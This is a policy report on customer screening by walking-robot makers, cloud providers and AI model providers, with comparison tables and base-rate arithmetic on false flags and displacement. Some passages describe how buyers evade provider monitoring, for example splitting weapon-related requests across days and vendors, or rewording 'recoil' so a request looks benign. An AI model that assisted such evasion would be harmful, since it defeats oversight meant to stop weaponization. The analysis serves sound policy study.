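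The words after "military purposes" weaken the promise considerably, because the buyer gives up only military uses that jeopardise national security. The disclaimer does not specify which nation's security, so any army that arms a robot to defend its own country can argue that it is protecting national security. The promise also does not cover a private owner who straps a rifle to a robot for a video, since that is not a military purpose.

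Unitree could still object to either buyer. Its list is open-ended, the disclaimer also forbids unauthorised modification and limits the product to "legitimate purposes", and Unitree reserves the final right to interpret the document. But the buyer promises less than Unitree did in the open letter, which covers every kind of weaponization, military or civilian.

Unitree's disclaimer describes no check on how buyers intend to use the robot. Buyers do not have to state a purpose, and they accept the terms by using the robot, without signing anything. They promise that they are not under sanctions or trade restrictions, and those who are "may not be able to register or use" the product's functions. Unitree could compare registration details with restricted-party lists, but the disclaimer does not commit it to this. Such a check would come after delivery and would show only who the buyer is.

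After footage appeared of armed Unitree robots in military exercises, the company said in August 2025 that it had always been a civilian business and that third parties had modified the robots, according to ThreatBeat's *The hidden system turning Chinese tech companies into military suppliers*. Even if that is true, it does not answer criticism of the company's screening, because Unitree had pledged to review its customers' intended applications when possible, and such a review is meant to anticipate what third parties will do.

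China's new export controls will require Unitree to get an end-user certificate for any robot that meets a threshold, which is more than its disclaimer requires. The disclaimer will still matter for robots below the thresholds, which may include its smaller consumer models.

### Makers that sell to armed forces

Ghost Robotics, a Philadelphia company, makes a four-legged robot called the Vision 60 and sells it mostly to militaries. Jiren Parikh, its chief executive until his death in 2022, said the company would not dictate how government customers used the robots and did not know what they did with them. But in remarks quoted in *Boston Dynamics, Agility and others pen letter condemning weaponized ‘general purpose’ robots*, he said Ghost sold only to the US and allied governments and refused orders from Russia and China, even from businesses. His successor, Gavin Kenneally, also told The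 Washington Times (2022) that the company sells only to the United States and its allies.

The customer base suits this approach. Kenneally told a US House subcommittee in 2023 that many branches of the US military used the Vision 60 and that it guarded the perimeters of eight Air Force bases (*Kenneally Testimony*). Ghost Robotics' *Advancing Missions with Advanced Technology* reports that the company has sold more than 1,000 robots and has more than 25 national security customers. The company also develops accessories with these customers. Kenneally told Janes in December 2025 that feedback from the US Army, Marine Corps and Air Force had shaped a robotic arm for bomb disposal and breaching (forcing a way into a building or position).

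A rule about the buyer's country is easier to apply than a rule about use. An air force is hard to impersonate, its location does not change after the sale, and Ghost does not need to predict what it will do. The rule guards against diversion to hostile states, but it does not prevent weaponization, which Ghost leaves to the customer, or stop an allied government from passing robots on. "Allied" also needs a definition, because alliances change and so has Ghost's ownership. The South Korean defence company LIG Nex1 bought a controlling 60 percent stake for $240 million, according to GRASP Lab's *Ghost Robotics Corporation and LIG Nex1 Announce Close of Acquisition*.

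Makers of humanoid robots are also divided over weaponization. Agility, Boston Dynamics and Unitree all make humanoids and signed the 2022 letter. Gadget Review's *SF Startup Pitches Trump on Militarizing Humanoid Robots* reports that Tesla and Figure AI have also pledged not to weaponize their robots. Foundation Future Industries, a San Francisco startup, instead seeks military customers and welcomes weapon attachments. It has a $24 million deal with the Pentagon, according to Semafor's *Pentagon taps humanoid robot startups*. The Next Web's *A startup with a bankrupt fintech CEO and a president’s son* reports that the company sent two of its Phantom robots to Ukraine in February 2026 to test them in logistics and reconnaissance.

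Foundation's chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, says that lethal decisions will remain under human control, according to eWeek's *This New Startup Plans to Deploy 50,000 Humanoid Robots by 2027*. That safeguard does not address who may buy the company's Phantom robots, which Foundation plans to sell to both warehouses and the military. A warehouse operator might then own a machine designed with combat in mind, so Foundation arguably has more reason to vet its civilian customers than a company that builds only for warehouses.

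Mike LeBlanc, a co-founder of Foundation, says in eWeek's *San Francisco Startup Pitches Armed Humanoid Robots to Trump Administration* that the lack of interest in weapons work among so many of his competitors has "really given us a clear path to deliver". The same article cites an estimate by the research firm Omdia that China accounted for about 90 percent of the 13,000 humanoids shipped worldwide last year, so a pledge that only American makers took seriously would cover a small part of the market.

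### How price and sales channels limit vetting

Vetting costs matter much less to a maker of expensive robots. When Boston Dynamics began selling Spot online in 2020, it charged just under $75,000 and sold only to commercial and industrial users in the United States, according to CBS News' *Dog-Like Robot 'Spot' From Boston Dynamics Now On Sale* (2020). If calling a buyer, reading its website and checking its references cost $500 in staff time, that would be less than 1 percent of Spot's price but a quarter of the price of a $2,000 robot. The maker of the cheaper robot also has more buyers to check, because it sells far more units for the same revenue.

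Lower prices have already drawn many customers away from Boston Dynamics, the vendor that asks more questions. Matthew Malchano (2026), the company's vice president of software, told a House subcommittee that Spot dominated the university research market from 2020 to 2022, and that cheaper Chinese robots, particularly Unitree's, had taken it over in the previous 12 to 18 months. He has an obvious interest in warning Congress about a competitor, but it is easy to believe that laboratories prefer a cheaper robot. This was not displacement in the strict sense, because nobody had refused these laboratories, but the effect on screening is similar, since they now buy from a company that appears to ask less. Malchano also lists public safety agencies in five US states that have adopted Chinese robot dogs, to which Boston Dynamics' requirement to publish a use policy does not apply.

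Robots can reach the end user through resellers, some of which put their own brand on the machine. Malchano cites a four-legged robot with a flamethrower, sold by a company called Throwflame. He considers the robot "obviously" a rebranded Unitree machine. If he is right, Unitree would have needed to vet Throwflame, because the reseller was supplying the weapon and questioning retail customers would have come too late. A maker can reduce this problem by requiring resellers to pass on its weapons ban and report the buyer of each robot by serial number, but it then has to check that they do.

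Governments can also close a sales channel altogether. In July 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission banned imports of new foreign-made humanoids, according to Scripps News' *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026). The ban removes the need to vet American buyers of those robots, but it does not affect machines already in the country, which owners can resell without telling the maker.

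Boston Dynamics sells researchers a separate licence that lets them program Spot's individual joints. The sale terms require only that buyers acknowledge the robot may then behave unexpectedly. Because the licence is separate, the company knows which customers have this access and could vet them more strictly, much as AI companies do in trusted-access schemes. Stricter vetting of developers would still miss many dangerous customers, because someone who wants to mount a gun on a walking robot needs only the standard walking software and a place to attach the weapon.

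### What technical limits could add

At the time of the letter, Boston Dynamics' head of policy, Brendan Schulman, named remote identification, data logging, payload detection and remote disabling as technical measures the industry might pursue, according to The American Genius. He modeled remote identification on the US rule requiring most drones to broadcast identifying data. A similar signal from a robot could help police trace an armed machine to its registered owner after an incident. It would not reveal the owner's purpose, and an owner with tools could remove the transmitter.

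Payload detection means recognising a weapon mounted on the robot. A legged robot can estimate how much it is carrying from the effort in its motors, but weight is a poor indicator of a weapon. The Vision 60 can carry 22 pounds (about 10 kilograms), and a 5-kilogram load could be a rifle and bracket or a camera mast. Recoil is more distinctive, but the robot can detect it only after the gun has fired. Cameras could be used to check for weapons on the robot's back, but the owner could cover them. Playter told the Senate forum that Boston Dynamics had experimented with detecting weaponization and found it "a complex, substantial undertaking". He proposed a government prize or research funding, partly to get the rest of the industry to invest.

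Remote disabling is technically simpler, and Boston Dynamics' contract already allows it. It works only if the robot is connected and someone has discovered the misuse. Stopping a robot can also be dangerous. Playter pointed out that an emergency stop on a staircase could drop the robot onto somebody below, and that if anyone could press the stop button, an armed suspect could use it on a police robot.

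Licence expiry would work even on a robot that its owner keeps offline. The robot would need a new authorisation from the maker at set intervals, for example every 30 days, and would stop working without one. A maker that learned of a weapon could withhold the next authorisation. Expiry would also help control resale, since a resold robot would soon stop working unless its new owner contacted the maker. The burden would fall mainly on honest customers who work without a network connection, for example in mines or secure plants. A skilled owner could still replace the software that checks the date.

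Both disabling and expiry give the maker power over a machine that somebody else depends on. Malchano warned Congress that a foreign government could use remote access to Chinese robots to sabotage a factory or halt a security patrol. An army or power company could reasonably raise the same objection to an American robot with a remote off switch. Universities and small firms would probably accept these limits more readily than the customers most likely to arm a robot.

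### The vendors compared

A company may also take steps that it does not publish. "None stated" therefore does not mean that a company does nothing.

| Vendor | Vetting before the sale | Contract terms | Technical limits | Monitoring and cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Dynamics, Spot sold | Checks names against US lists; discusses intended use; no sales to individuals for non-commercial use | Bans weapons, harm and intimidation; US police must publish a use policy | May disable functions; has experimented with weapon detection | Contact after the sale; ends licence, updates and repairs |
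| Boston Dynamics, Spot leased | Discusses intended use | Same bans; no sublease without consent | Same robot | Inspection on ten days' notice; repossession |
| Unitree | Pledges to review uses "when possible"; disclaimer describes no check | Buyer promises to avoid some military uses; no unauthorised modification | Pledges to explore them | Sanctioned users may be unable to register |
| Agility, ANYbotics, Clearpath | Pledge to review uses "when possible" | Pledge not to support weaponization | Pledge to explore them | None stated |
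| Open Robotics | None; anyone can download the software | Permissive licences | None | Withholds its own help from weapons projects |
| Ghost Robotics | Sells only to the US and allied countries | Leaves use to government customers | None stated | None stated |
| Foundation | Seeks military customers; no civilian vetting stated | None stated | Says humans will control lethal decisions | None stated |

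## How cloud and model providers vet their customers

A company that rents out computing power, or runs an AI model for its customers, keeps the machine in its own building, so it can measure use as it happens and cut a customer off within minutes. Boston Dynamics, by contrast, has to give ten days' notice before it inspects a leased robot. Yet until recently US export law gave computing and model providers less reason than exporters to find out who their customers were. BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

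### A proposal to check the largest customers

A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced US chip could still rent time on one from a cloud company. To address this, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed making cloud companies identify their largest AI customers. It opposed a blanket ban on Chinese access, partly because a ban would push those customers toward other suppliers. It also argued that rented chips are easier to control than sold ones, because an exporter cannot take back a chip or limit what the buyer does with it, while a cloud company knows how much computing each customer uses and can stop supplying it.

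The checks would apply to any customer whose total computing use passes a threshold. Egan and Heim suggested starting at roughly the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, two of the leading models of 2023. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million, so the scheme would have covered only a handful of models at first.

A cloud company can work out a customer's total computation from the chip-hours it bills. Suppose the threshold is 2 × 10²⁵ operations (single calculations) and a customer rents 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. At full speed, the chips together do 10¹⁹ operations a second and reach the threshold in about 23 days. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at levels such as 50 and 80 percent, which would come around days 12 and 19. If the customer has not passed the checks when it reaches the threshold, the provider ends its access. Chips rarely run at full speed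 for weeks, so a count based on hours rented will tend to trigger the checks early.

The provider would collect company records, the names of directors, and identity details for each beneficial owner, meaning anyone who controls the company or owns at least a quarter of it. It would verify these against government registries. It would also ask, in general terms, what the computing is for and, where relevant, who else will use it.

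Providers would report to the government only those large customers that match a "high-risk" profile. That profile might include being on the Entity List, strong ties to a country of concern, or funding from an unclear source. A request for far more computing than today's leading models need could also count. Providers would keep records of both the customers they served and those they refused, which would give investigators information that robot makers do not publish.

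Egan and Heim left small users out because monitoring all AI work would burden the industry and produce too much information to be useful. They concede that some models that need little computing power already raise concerns about biochemical weapons, but leave these to other safeguards. Training a vision model for an armed robot for a week on eight of the chips in the example uses about 5 × 10²¹ operations, roughly one four-thousandth of the threshold.

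A large customer could also try to stay below the threshold by splitting a project among several providers. Bank customers split up their cash transactions in the same way after banks had to report those above $10,000. Cloud companies could look for customers they have in common, but US antitrust law may restrict what competitors tell each other. Egan and Heim point to cryptographic methods that let two firms find the names on both their customer lists without revealing the rest.

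The history of banking also suggests that a legal duty achieves little unless regulators penalize violations. Regulators hardly enforced the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985, but customers also became more evasive.

### What a cloud company can see

By 2024 Heim and colleagues had compared the kinds of data cloud companies hold and how easily customers could falsify each. Providers already have names, billing addresses, card details and IP addresses on file, but a customer can fake many of them. Records of which chips a customer rented and for how long are very hard to alter. Providers also measure electricity use and traffic between machines to keep their data centres running. A customer could disguise those patterns by changing how its program runs, though this would probably slow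 the program down.

Many providers sell privacy as part of the service, and some offer "confidential computing", which prevents them from seeing the customer's code and data. They can still partly check a customer's stated purpose against the hardware it orders. If a customer says it is running a finished model but orders the kind of cluster used for training, the provider can ask why, much as a bank asks about deposits that don't fit the account.

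Heim and colleagues suggest vetting the few customers who need enormous clusters the way banks vet high-risk clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on who really owns the company. Such reports are affordable when the customer is spending tens of millions of dollars, but they aren't worth buying for a $200 account.

Providers can easily close an account, and routinely do, but they currently can't shut down one particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. If a customer runs a crop-monitoring model and a targeting model on one account, a provider that learns of the targeting model has to cut off both or neither.

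### US rules on cloud customers

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that US cloud companies identify, assess and track their foreign customers. It also wanted the power to ban or restrict service to particular foreigners, or to whole jurisdictions, found to have abused US cloud services for cyberattacks (Egan, Simon and colleagues, *Know Your Cloud Customer*, Skadden, 2024). The checks would have covered beneficial owners, and foreign resellers of US services would have had to make them too (Miller & Chevalier, *Trade Compliance Flash*, 2024). Providers would also have reported transactions that could result in a foreigner training a large model useful for malicious cyber activity (Gibson Dunn, *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*).

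Unlike Egan and Heim's proposal, this one covered foreign customers well below the level of a leading AI developer and left out Americans entirely. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, lists it as proposed and not enacted, in a summary based on a March 2025 copy. President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind the proposal, President Biden's order on AI, in January 2025.

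In November 2026, BIS introduced a licence rule for advanced chips in data centres that supply a "significant volume" of computing to Chinese companies. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also requires chip exporters and data centres to check whether anyone in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. The licence requirement also covers customers whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what a shopper sees next, are exempt.

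Morrison Foerster put the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's peak speed by the length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip released in 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. The rule measures how much computing power a customer can access at one time, whereas Egan and Heim proposed measuring the customer's total use. At full speed, 760 H100s would take about ten months to perform the 2 × 10²⁵ operations in the earlier example, so the rule covers much smaller customers than their scheme would have.

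BIS also counts linked data centres as one if they share work as a unified whole, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by spreading a Chinese customer's jobs across three such sites. A data centre that starts with permitted customers and later takes on a Chinese one needs a licence at that point, even if it had no part in the original export. This rule legally covers changes of purpose, which end-user statements handle badly, but BIS still has to find out about the new customer. Data centres that already served Chinese customers have 90 days from November 19, 2026 to obtain a licence.

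Nvidia warned its customers about the rule within days (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*). The trade it concerns often involves intermediaries. Megaspeed, a data-centre company with an office in Singapore, is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to US chips (McQue, 2026, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*). In such a case, the chip exporter's paperwork could be entirely accurate, since the chips would go to Singapore and stay there.

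The new rule covers exports and transfers of chips, so it does not obviously reach a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate remote access itself. The House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to *House passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). It was still waiting for a Senate vote at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). The bill covers foreign persons who use a controlled item over a network from somewhere other than its physical location, and BIS would decide which items and countries to restrict. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* supports the aim but argues that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly.

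The Cloud Security Act, which two House members introduced in June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Josh Gottheimer, a sponsor, said it would give companies "the legal clarity they need" to report. The bill would help providers that already monitor their customers but would not require others to start.

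### Who may use a hosted model

Heim and colleagues left ready-made AI models out of their proposals. A customer who sends questions to a hosted model rents no chips and trains nothing, so a threshold on computing is a poor measure of the risk. The model provider decides whom to serve, mostly under its own terms.

The simplest way to screen customers is by country. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each publish a list of places where they offer their models, and none of the lists has included mainland China. This screening relies largely on IP addresses, phone numbers and payment details, which Heim and colleagues describe as easy to fake.

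A country list also misses foreign subsidiaries. In September 2025 Anthropic began refusing customers more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places it does not serve, wherever the subsidiary operates. BIS issued its Affiliates Rule the same month, with a similar ownership test. Unlike the BIS rule, Anthropic's applies even when the parent is not on any government list. A Singapore software firm with a clean record and a Chinese company as majority owner could buy a robot that is not export-controlled from a US maker, but it could not open an account with Anthropic.

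In April 2025, OpenAI added an identity check for organisations that wanted to use its most advanced models through its API. Someone at the organisation must present a government-issued identity document from a supported country, and each document can verify only one organisation every 90 days. This limit slows down anyone trying to replace a banned account or set up many accounts at once. The check links the account to a real person but does not establish what that person plans to do with the model.

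The providers' weapons clauses vary as much as those of the robot makers. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid using its services to develop, procure or use weapons, including conventional ones. They also forbid national security and intelligence work unless OpenAI has reviewed and approved it, so military customers face a manual review that ordinary businesses do not. Anthropic forbids using its models to design or produce weapons. In 2024 it began granting selected government agencies exceptions for work such as analysing foreign intelligence, but it kept the weapons ban for them. Google's generative AI policy of December 2024 focuses on illegal activity and violent extremism, neither of which covers a lawful weapons project.

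### Trusted access

Trusted access is a scheme in which a provider gives riskier capabilities only to customers who pass extra vetting. It is meant for requests that are dangerous from one customer and useful from another. For example, a hospital's security team and a criminal may both ask a model to find a flaw in the same program and show how an attacker would use it. If the provider treats them the same, it must either refuse the hospital or help the criminal.

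OpenAI opened a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Individuals could join by verifying their identity, and companies could request access for a whole team. Researchers who needed a model with fewer restrictions could apply to an invitation-only tier. Members still could not use the models to steal data, create malware or test systems without authorisation, and automated monitoring continued. The lower tier relies mainly on identity checks, on the theory that attackers avoid giving their names. This should deter casual offenders more than government hackers, who can obtain convincing documents or recruit a real employee.

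Anthropic was more restrictive with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Citing a leap in the model's hacking ability, it withheld general release and gave the model to selected organisations to secure their own software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Choosing the customers avoids many false applications, since a known software company is hard to impersonate, but it also excludes competent defenders Anthropic has never heard of, such as a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a review of the public evidence published that June by the research institute Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

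In June 2026 Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, so customers could use the stronger model for most work without special vetting. Because such restrictions apply to individual requests, a provider can reserve its vetting staff for customers who repeatedly trigger them.

Providers can check more evidence about customers in biology than in cybersecurity. If a vaccine laboratory wants help altering a viral protein, the provider can confirm that the laboratory exists, read the lead scientist's publications, and ask for proof that the laboratory's biosafety committee, which reviews risky experiments, approved the work. It can then allow named scientists to get help with that family of viruses and keep its usual refusals for everything else. If the provider logs requests, it can compare later ones with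 the approved project. A question about a different virus might mean a new grant, a curious student or a stolen password, and the provider can return the account to ordinary access while it asks the laboratory about it.

The declaration still matters here, but mainly as something to compare with the log, which a robot maker does not have.

Vetting an institute does not vet everyone who works there. Four named scientists can share one login, and an employee who turns malicious has already passed the checks. A programme that grants access to a whole team relies on the customer to remove people who leave. The provider can require separate accounts and a second proof of identity at login. These are ordinary security measures, but they take up the customer's time, and a provider competing for that customer may hesitate to insist on them.

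### The limits of watching use

In principle, a model provider can examine every request, so it does not have to rely on what customers say about their purpose. Staff could not read millions of conversations, so automated classifiers screen them first and people review what the classifiers flag. These reviews can also give the provider knowledge, in the legal sense, of a forbidden use, which a web shop selling robots would never acquire.

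A request shows only part of a project. Code that keeps a camera on a moving object works equally well for a wildlife photographer and a gunner. A careful customer can ask for the tracking code one day, the motor control the next, and the trigger circuit from another company. Egan and Heim worried about the same kind of splitting in cloud computing, but it is harder to detect here because each piece is just a written request that costs almost nothing.

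Privacy also limits what providers can monitor. By default, OpenAI has kept API requests for up to 30 days to detect abuse, but it has let approved customers opt out of storage. Banks, hospitals and weapons developers all have good reason to want this option. Without storage, a provider can still block a single alarming request as it arrives, but it cannot look for a pattern across three months of requests. It could compensate by vetting customers more thoroughly before granting them the option.

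Many people use a model through another company's product, in which case the provider's direct customer is that company. If a firm sells a robot-programming assistant built on a hosted model, the provider sees the assistant's requests and perhaps an anonymous user number. The provider can require the firm to vet its users, as the 2024 cloud proposal would have required of foreign resellers, or it can cut off the firm. Cutting off the firm would also cut off every honest user of the assistant, so the provider has a reason to tolerate some misuse.

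The provider of an open-weight model can set licence terms, but it has no customer to vet. The licence that the Chinese company DeepSeek wrote for its early models in 2023 banned military use "in any way". In January 2025 DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT licence, a standard software licence that places no limits on use. The change probably made little difference to an army, because DeepSeek had no practical way to learn who ran any of these models on a private computer. DeepSeek also runs its models as a hosted service, where it can monitor users and cut them off like any other provider, but anyone it turns away can download the weights.

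### The four practices compared

Export checks are the most formal of the four, and for some products they now cover much more than the named buyer. The controls on advanced chips apply to companies headquartered in China or Macau wherever they operate, so *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) advises exporters to trace each customer's ultimate owners. The table lists trusted access separately from ordinary model accounts because the two require very different proof.

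| Practice | Who is checked | On what proof | How often | Power to stop use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export of a controlled item | Buyer, end user and intermediaries; for advanced chips, ultimate owners too | List searches, company records, end-user statement where the law or licence requires one | At each sale or licence; later checks are uncommon | Government can refuse the licence or punish a violation, but the goods are gone |
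| Robot sale | Usually the buyer; sometimes only a distributor | Conversation about use at some makers, a promise at others | Once, with chance contact at repairs and updates | Ending updates and service; remote disabling if the robot is connected |
| Cloud computing | Account holder; under the November 2026 rule, owners of large customers of data centres abroad | Payment details; company and ownership records for large customers | At sign-up; amount of use measured continuously | Immediate, but for the whole account |
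| Hosted model | Account holder, seldom the users of a reseller's product | Location and payment; an identity document for some models | At sign-up; requests can be examined continuously | Immediate, for one request or the whole account |
| Trusted access | Named people or a selected organisation | Identity, employer and, in some schemes, the project | On application; requests can be examined continuously | Immediate; can return the customer to ordinary access |
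| Open-weight model | Nobody | Acceptance of a licence | Never | None |

Suppose the university laboratory with ten robots wins its defence grant and decides to mount a gun on one of them. The robot maker learns of this only if somebody tells it or sends the robot in for repair. The laboratory's cloud provider sees eight more chips in use for a week, which is normal for a robotics group. The model provider has the best chance of noticing, because an engineer may ask its model for code that keeps a walking robot steady under recoil. But if the engineer writes "a sudden backward push" instead of "recoil", the request looks like research on walking over rubble. If the laboratory runs an open-weight model on its own computer, the model provider doesn't see the request at all.

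## What screening can achieve in principle

Most people who buy a walking robot or open an AI account have no plan to build a weapon. Because so few do, even a seller with good checks will wrongly suspect many honest customers. Some of the dangerous buyers it refuses will also get the product elsewhere.

### Why most flags are wrong

Unitree sold 33,294 four-legged robots from 2023 to 2025, according to prospectus figures reported in China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector*. As an illustration, we can treat each robot as a separate order and assume that 1 percent of orders are headed for misuse, that screening flags 80 percent of those, and that it wrongly flags 5 percent of legitimate orders. All three rates are invented because nobody knows the real ones.

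About 333 orders would then be dangerous. Screening would flag 266 of them and miss 67. It would also flag 1,648 honest orders, so only about 14 percent of flags would be right. In general, if b is the share of orders headed for misuse (the base rate), d is the detection rate and f is the rate of false flags:

share of flags that are right = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

The table changes one assumption at a time.

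| Assumption changed | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 266 | 1,648 | 14% |
| Base rate 0.1% | 27 | 1,663 | 1.6% |
| Base rate 5% | 1,332 | 1,581 | 46% |
| Detection rate 50% | 166 | 1,648 | 9% |
| Detection rate 95% | 316 | 1,648 | 16% |
| False-flag rate 1% | 266 | 330 | 45% |
| False-flag rate 10% | 266 | 3,296 | 7% |

Because so few orders are dangerous, catching a larger share of them barely raises the proportion of flags that are correct. Reducing false flags raises it much more, and the base rate, which is the share of all orders that are dangerous, has the largest effect.

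The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reached the same conclusion about lie-detector tests for staff at US security agencies. In one example, 20 of 10,000 employees are serious security violators. A test set to catch 16 of them would also flag about 1,600 innocent employees, even if it were more accurate than real polygraphs are likely to be. In another example, a weaker test catches half of the guilty. If the people tested are suspects with a 50 percent chance of guilt, 81 percent of those who fail are guilty, but in a workforce with one spy per thousand, only 0.4 percent of those who fail are guilty.

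A check that is nearly useless on all orders can therefore work well on orders that already look odd, which is a reason to screen in two stages. If staff checked the 1,914 flagged robot orders again with the same error rates, they would refuse 213 dangerous orders and 82 honest ones, so 72 percent of refusals would be right. But the seller would miss 120 dangerous orders instead of 67. The second check also has to use new evidence, because a laboratory flagged for an odd address would be flagged again if staff only rechecked the address.

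The second stage is affordable for a large maker. Banks spend an average of 21.41 hours on each suspicious activity report, according to an industry survey in Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report*. FinCEN's estimate was 1.98 hours. Even at the higher figure, the 1,914 flags would take about 41,000 hours, or seven full-time employees over three years. Unitree's 2025 revenue was 1.70 billion yuan, about $250 million. The first stage is harder because it needs a cheap filter that catches 80 percent of dangerous orders and flags only 5 percent of the others. A web shop that asks for little more than a delivery address has almost no data for building such a filter.

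Banks have far more data than vendors and still produce mostly unproductive flags. The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey of 19 US banks, found that the banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports. At banks that kept track, investigators followed up with the bank on a median of 4 percent of the reports. Checks against sanctions lists produced true matches at a median rate of 0.00004 percent. The 4 percent probably understates how useful the reports are, because investigators can use a report without contacting the bank that filed it, and because the institute lobbies for banks, which want lighter rules.

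### Refused buyers who go elsewhere

A second formula allows for displacement, since a refused buyer may get a similar robot from somebody else:

share of misuse prevented = s × d × (1 − r)

To estimate the share of misuse that screening prevents, multiply the share of dangerous purchases attempted at vendors who screen by the detection rate and by the share of refused buyers who find no other source. If buyers attempt half of these purchases at vendors who screen, those vendors detect 80 percent of them, and 70 percent of refused buyers find another source, screening prevents 12 percent of the misuse.

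Perfect detection would raise that only to 15 percent. If the share of refused buyers who find another source fell by half, to 35 percent, screening would prevent 26 percent. A vendor that already screens reasonably well could therefore do more good by persuading its resellers and competitors to screen than by improving its own checks.

The three numbers also affect one another. Dangerous buyers will avoid vendors with a reputation for asking questions, so s may be well below those vendors' share of the market. If s is 20 percent, screening prevents less than 5 percent of misuse. If more vendors screen, refused buyers have fewer alternatives, but they can still keep trying. A buyer who tries three vendors, each with an independent 80 percent chance of catching them, has only a 51 percent chance of being refused by all three. Vendors could close this gap by sharing the names of refused buyers,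 but then an honest laboratory refused by mistake would be flagged to every other vendor.

Similar controls apply to chemicals that have ordinary uses but also go into illegal drugs. *Does Regulating Drug Precursors Affect Illicit Drug Markets?* (Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray, 2025) reviewed 26 studies of 37 such controls and found 14 effective. The others covered chemicals that drug makers weren't using, affected only small producers, or failed because suppliers found new sources.

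Many US states restricted sales of cold medicines containing pseudoephedrine, an ingredient of methamphetamine. One of the reviewed studies found that seizures of illegal laboratories fell by 36 percent, but that the drug's price and consumption did not change. One explanation, from another reviewed study by Freylejer and Orr, is that imports from Mexico replaced much of the lost production, which cancelled 62 to 83 percent of the price rise that the restrictions would otherwise have caused. This percentage is not the same quantity as r, but it suggests that 70 percent is a plausible value for r. Because seizures fell without a change in drug use, vendors' counts of refusals may also be a poor measure of whether screening reduces misuse.

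Research on ordinary crime is more encouraging. A 2008 review of crime-prevention projects by Guerette and Bowers, which the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing summarises, found displacement in 26 percent of the instances where researchers looked for it. In 27 percent, the benefits spread beyond the project's targets. The 26 percent figure measures how often any displacement occurred, not how many offenders moved elsewhere. The findings also probably apply to some robot buyers better than others. Someone who wants an armed robot for a video may give up after one refusal, but an army's purchasing agent will not.

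### When partial screening still helps

The displacement formula treats a purchase from another source as a complete failure. This is too pessimistic, because finding another source can take time and money.

Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, studied a 1995 US government operation that cut off supplies of methamphetamine ingredients. The drug's price tripled, its purity fell from 90 to 20 percent, and related hospital admissions dropped by half. The price returned to normal within four months, and purity and admissions were nearly back to their earlier levels within eighteen. If screening caused a similar delay, it would matter to someone who wants an armed robot for a particular attack, but much less to an army building up a stock over several years.

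Controls can work for longer if they also cover substitutes. In 2006, the United States began regulating sodium permanganate, which cocaine producers could use in place of an already controlled chemical. Giommoni and colleagues report that cocaine seizures and use fell, with little or no recovery five to eight years later. Similarly, if the few makers of cheap four-legged robots all adopted the same checks, a refused buyer would have to accept a worse alternative.

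Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, argue that a check buyers can evade can still be worthwhile if it makes evasion more expensive. A refused robot buyer might pay a reseller extra, go without spare parts and updates, or settle for a wheeled machine that can't climb stairs.

Screening also leaves records that can help a later investigation. Criminal investigators at the IRS, the US tax agency, searched banks' reports in 94 percent of their cases in 2025 (IRS 2026). Nearly 89 percent of the cases had a report tied to the subject, but only 11.7 percent began with one, according to Accounting Today's *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations*. Investigators thus consulted the reports in open cases much more often than they opened a case because of one. A match does not prove that the report helped. Law enforcement agencies accessed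 only about 5.4 percent of the reports on large cash transactions that banks filed from 2014 to 2023, according to a government audit described in regreport.info's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024).

A robot maker could keep a list of serial numbers and first buyers at very little cost. If an armed robot turned up, investigators could start with that list. The maker would not have to judge anyone's intentions, so the list would produce no false flags.

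Screening may also deter people from trying to buy. The National Research Council suggests that even a test that catches few spies can deter some, as long as people are unsure how strict it is. This deterrence would weaken if everyone knew that nobody failed.

Whether deterrence reduces misuse or only moves it to other vendors depends partly on whether buyers can see which vendors screen. Hotte and Van Ypersele, in *Individual Protection Against Property Crime*, show in a formal model that visible protection diverts criminals to other victims, while hidden protection deters them generally. Ayres and Levitt tested the second effect in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, a study of Lojack, a hidden transmitter that lets police track a stolen car. Thieves cannot tell which cars have Lojack, and car theft fell sharply where it was available.

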